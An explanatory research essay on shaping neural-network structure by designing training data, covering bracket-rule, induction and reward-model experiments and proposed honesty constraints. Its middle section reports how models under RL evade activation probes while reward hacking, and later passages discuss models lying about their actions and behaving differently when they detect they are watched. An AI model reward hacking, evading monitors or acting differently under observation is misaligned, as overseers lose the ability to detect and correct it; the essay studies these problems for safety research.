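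The bracket experiment needed trained networks that represented each rule. The three networks that represented Nested gave its answer on about 91% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. The three that represented Equal-Count gave Nested's answer on 11%, 0.1% and none of the strings. Sorting the networks this way required a test written by people who already knew both rules.

Murfet thinks that hard cases will always need this kind of knowledge. In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him and Hoogland, he calls progress on interpretability "essential" for reshaping a complex behaviour through data. He doubts that engineers could do this just by finding some good examples, adding them at step 12,000 and telling the model to "be good". They would first need to know how the mechanism behind the behaviour had formed.

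Engineers can often design effective training data without first reading the network. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced misaligned choices with documents they had chosen for their content alone. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gives another example. While developing Claude 4, Anthropic noticed through ordinary tests of behaviour that the model was following harmful system prompts (system prompts are instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts). According to Labenz, the company had accidentally left out a dataset written to teach the model how to handle such prompts. This was an easy case for data design because people could write down the behaviour they wanted and test for it directly.

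The reward-model experiment in *Patterning in Practice* needed measurements but very little interpretation. The researchers had no unbiased model to imitate and had not located a mechanism for rewarding length. Their main target was a change in loss of 2 on the Easy comparisons, −1 on the Normal ones and −2 on the Hard ones. They did not need to work out what algorithm the network ran. Patterning always needs measurements from a trained network, but it requires interpreting the network's structure only if the target is internal.

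### A structure that no network has yet

A response matrix can describe only networks that exist. If all 30 of the bracket networks had learned Equal-Count, Wang and Murfet could still have measured how each string affected that solution's local learning coefficient (LLC), but they would have had no Nested solution to compare it with.

Suppose a designer wants to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count solution by 1 so that training favours the Nested solution. One unit of string A raises the LLC of both solutions by 1, while one unit of string B raises Equal-Count's by 0.5 and leaves Nested's unchanged.

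| What she has measured | Units of A | Units of B | Change for Equal-Count | Change for Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-Count only | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Both solutions | 0 | 2 | +1 | 0 |

With only the Equal-Count measurements, she hits her target but gains almost nothing, because the LLC of the solution she wants rises nearly as much. This is awkward for alignment, because no existing network is known to have the structures people most want, such as dependable honesty in a very capable model.

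She could train many networks and hope that one has the structure. If one bracket network in a thousand learned the rule she wanted, training 3,000 would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody could afford to train that many large language models.

The network the designer measures does not have to be the one she trains, and measuring a smaller one would take less compute. In *Patterning in Practice*, data weights computed on a 9-billion-parameter model also worked on a 27-billion-parameter one. This approach helps with any structure that small models share with larger ones. But a mechanism that appears only in very capable models, as pretending to be aligned might, can't be measured in a small model.

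Imperfect examples may also be good enough. The networks that represented Nested were wrong on about 9% of the OOD strings, but Wang and Murfet still got a useful direction from them. A designer could train on the improved data, pick the networks closest to what she wants, measure those and repeat. Goodfire compares conventional training to selective breeding and its own aim to genetic engineering, and this procedure would be close to breeding. It can achieve a lot, but only if some networks in each round vary in the right direction.

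Another option is to reason by analogy from an existing structure. Wang and Murfet grew the curly-bracket fin by copying the pattern behind the spacing fin. Brackets are very similar to spaces in this respect, but it is much harder to say which existing structure honesty would resemble.

Finally, the designer could describe only what she doesn't want. A constraint that forbids a response needs examples of the bad pattern but not of the good structure. But pushing networks away from one solution doesn't determine which other solution they will reach (see the table's first row).

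### Changing the data to test a reading

A description of a network can fit every observation so far and still be wrong. A researcher who claims that certain tokens lead a network to form a certain circuit can test the claim by training a new network without the learning signal from those tokens. Hoogland compares this with a gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene and see how the embryo develops. His example is an experiment in which researchers edited the training data to remove a feature from the model.

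How much she learns depends on how likely the result would be if her reading were wrong. If the predicted result has a 90% chance when she is right and a 10% chance when she is wrong, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of her reading by nine. If it has an 80% chance even when she is wrong, the odds rise by only an eighth.

The induction experiment is closer to the second case. Removing the training signal from almost any large collection of repeated phrases would probably have hindered induction heads, whatever the second component represents. The almost nested strings were a stricter test because their effect was harder to predict. The almost equal strings were stricter still in one respect, since part of the prediction failed. It took retraining the networks and measuring them again to reveal that the theory or the measurements were missing something.

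An intervention can also show how much of an effect a reading explains. The reward-model researchers blamed certain pairs for the collapse in accuracy on harmless but alarming questions. When they reset the weights of those pairs, the drop in accuracy shrank by roughly 70%, so something else must account for the rest.

Negative results are harder to interpret. If a structure still appears after the data thought to produce it is removed, the reading may be wrong, or other data may have taught the network the same thing, just as a second gene may compensate for one that biologists have disabled in an embryo. Even a positive result shows only that the data mattered for the structure, not which algorithm the structure runs.

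The same kind of test could settle a disagreement that Murfet describes in The Cognitive Revolution. He worries that nobody knows how the structures found by sparse autoencoders relate to training, or whether they will therefore survive more of it. When he put this to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Olah replied that fine-tuning probably reuses existing circuits for new purposes. If Olah is right, researchers should be able to predict from a fine-tuning dataset which circuits fine-tuning will reuse.

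Goodfire argues that steering training gives interpretability a measure of progress. In its view, most proposed interpretability benchmarks have no clear connection to results that matter, whereas anyone can check whether a tool helped training produce the intended model. This is a good standard as long as the prediction of what training would do came from reading the network. Engineers also get the results they want by trial and error, and those successes aren't evidence that anyone understood the network.

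### When the target is also the test

If a designer chooses data to move a measurement and then uses the same measurement to confirm that she succeeded, she may have changed only the measurement. Reinforcement learning provides clear evidence of this problem.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. The researchers lowered the reward when a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, detected reward hacking. In a second version, they used a judge instead of the probe. With simple penalties based on either one, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models performed worse than a baseline that did not reward hack.

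The researchers distinguish two ways for a model to escape a probe:

- **Semantic evasion.** The model produces outputs that the probe would have misjudged even before training.
- **Representation evasion.** The model changes its internal activations so that the probe no longer recognises what it is doing.

To distinguish semantic evasion from representation evasion, the researchers compared the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once reward hacking was already the main behaviour. All of this happened within the first 200 steps, even though the probe affected training only by lowering the reward. The researchers consider representation evasion more worrying because it might also defeat other interpretability tools, without any obvious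 sign in the model's answers.

Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe fails, but says fairly simple changes can fix this. In its work on reducing hallucinations, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead of the model being trained. The model can then improve its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations when it read the trained model.

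A frozen copy should make representation evasion ineffective, but semantic evasion would still be possible. Since semantic evasion came first in the reward-hacking runs, a frozen copy alone might not have prevented them from going wrong. Perhaps hallucinations are harder to disguise in text than reward hacking, or Goodfire's probe made fewer mistakes at the start.

Goodfire argues more broadly that training methods should not work against gradient descent. Suppose some examples contain correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate, and an engineer wants the model to learn only the mathematics. She could delete the part of each weight update that points along the model's "pirate" direction. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the examples still reward pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. It is better to change what the model learns from the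 examples in the first place.

This favours data design, which can remove the reward for learning a pattern. If the training data no longer reward pirate talk, gradient descent has no obstacle to work around. But the advantage disappears when something useful depends on the unwanted pattern and the data have to keep rewarding it.

Patterning also puts less optimization pressure on its measurements than a probe penalty does. Wang and Murfet fix the data before training, and the training loss contains no susceptibilities, so training doesn't reward a network for producing misleading susceptibility estimates. Any pressure comes from designing the data, because the pseudoinverse may move the chosen quantities for the wrong reason and researchers may try several targets before choosing one. The planned online version would increase this pressure because it would measure repeatedly during training.

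The reward model is a mild example of a result falling short of its target. RM-Bench tests for biases towards both length and formatting, but *Patterning in Practice* concludes that the new data weights were not really acting against formatting separately from length. Pairs whose preferred answer had more bullet points tended to get lower weights (a correlation of −0.073), but the correlation was +0.005 among the 17,029 pairs whose two answers differed by fewer than 30 words.

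A separate check is the obvious protection, and Wang and Murfet's experiments differ in how good theirs were.

| Experiment | How they chose the data | Checks based on posterior sampling | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | Inspecting a map of susceptibilities | A new map | Loss on text |
| Induction circuit | Scores on the second component | Responses to repeated phrases | Attention-pattern scores, loss on text |
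| Bracket rules | Differences in susceptibility | LLCs on the new data | OOD accuracy |

The induction experiment has the best check, because the attention-pattern scores directly measure where each head attends. They could have contradicted the susceptibilities but did not. OOD accuracy is also independent of the sampler, although it was used to sort the original networks and so helped set the target. No network was trained on the OOD strings, so none could have learned to pass that test directly. But Nested rejects all of these strings, so a network could score high by rejecting them without checking nesting. The only evidence for the new fins is the same kind of map that suggested them.

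Goodfire proposes making this separation a rule, with one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, so it suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. For testing, it suggests slower, more flexible tools, including AI agents that investigate a model at length. It concedes that these solutions are still hypothetical, and that tools with the same assumptions may fail together. If each of two tools misses a dangerous mechanism 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time when they aren't. Susceptibilities and tests of behaviour, for example, both miss any mechanism that stays inactive on every input tried.

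### Forbidding a response to deception

In an appendix on alignment, Wang and Murfet suggest stating safety requirements as constraints on posterior averages. As illustrations only, they offer "computations should not differ significantly between these distributions" for robustness and "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data" for honesty. They also propose studying misaligned models, recording the structural signs of what went wrong, and turning those signs into further constraints.

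The honesty constraint goes beyond the published method. A component's response to deceptive text is a susceptibility, and the experiments so far have used susceptibilities to change other quantities. To push the response itself towards zero, a designer would need to know how it changes when the data change. Let φ be the component's observable, ψ the loss on deceptive text relative to ordinary text, and ΔL the loss difference for the data she plans to add. If the definitions of φ and ψ stay fixed, differentiating the covariance formula once more gives

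dχ/dh = nβ ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(ψ − ⟨ψ⟩)(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)⟩.

This is an average of three fluctuations multiplied together, which usually takes more samples to estimate than a covariance. The induction experiment weakened the response to repeated phrases, but Wang and Murfet had not calculated the change beforehand.

A more basic objection is that a network may need to represent deception to recognise it. A model that warns a user about a scam, or checks another model's honesty, has to tell deceptive text from honest text, and the components that do so will respond to deception. In the induction experiment, networks with no training signal for repeated phrases became bad at predicting repetition, rather than learning about it and holding back. A blanket ban on deception might likewise produce a network that doesn't respond to deception, which might make it easier to fool and no more honest.

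The constraint's wording also covers components that do good. Wang and Murfet explain that when the induction circuit forms, it promotes the repeated continuation while other heads suppress it. All of these heads respond to repetition. Similarly, a component that made lies less likely would also respond to deception, so the constraint would remove it along with the components that made lies more likely.

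A narrower rule would address much of this. Each susceptibility concerns one continuation in one context, so a designer could restrict only the components that make the model's own answers more deceptive. Those components could still respond to other people's lies. The designer should also limit the total response across components, because a mechanism can be spread over many of them. If a total response of 1 is shared equally among 16 heads, each head's response is only about 0.06. With a measurement error of 0.1 per head, every head would look harmless, but the total would be 2.5 times its own error if the errors were independent.

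To use the narrower rule, she would need examples of the model's own lies, which may not be identifiable from the text. A model that writes that it has deleted a file when the file is still there is lying if it represents the file as still there, and otherwise mistaken. Two networks could write the same sentence in the same context with only one of them lying. Labeling the examples correctly would require finding out what each network represents as true, so this constraint also depends on reading the network.

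The robustness constraint avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require a network to lack any information. A designer might require the network to perform the same computations on requests with and without signs that someone is watching, but she would need pairs of requests that differ in no other way that matters. A network that behaved equally badly on both would also satisfy the constraint, so she would have to combine it with ordinary tests of behaviour. If the network detected that the supposedly unwatched requests were staged, the constraint would cover only its behaviour in tests.

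Wang and Murfet say that the connection between their observables and later behaviour, including safety properties, "requires further study". Their experiments connect observables with attention heads and answers about brackets. Nobody has yet measured how often a language model that meets such a constraint is also more honest.
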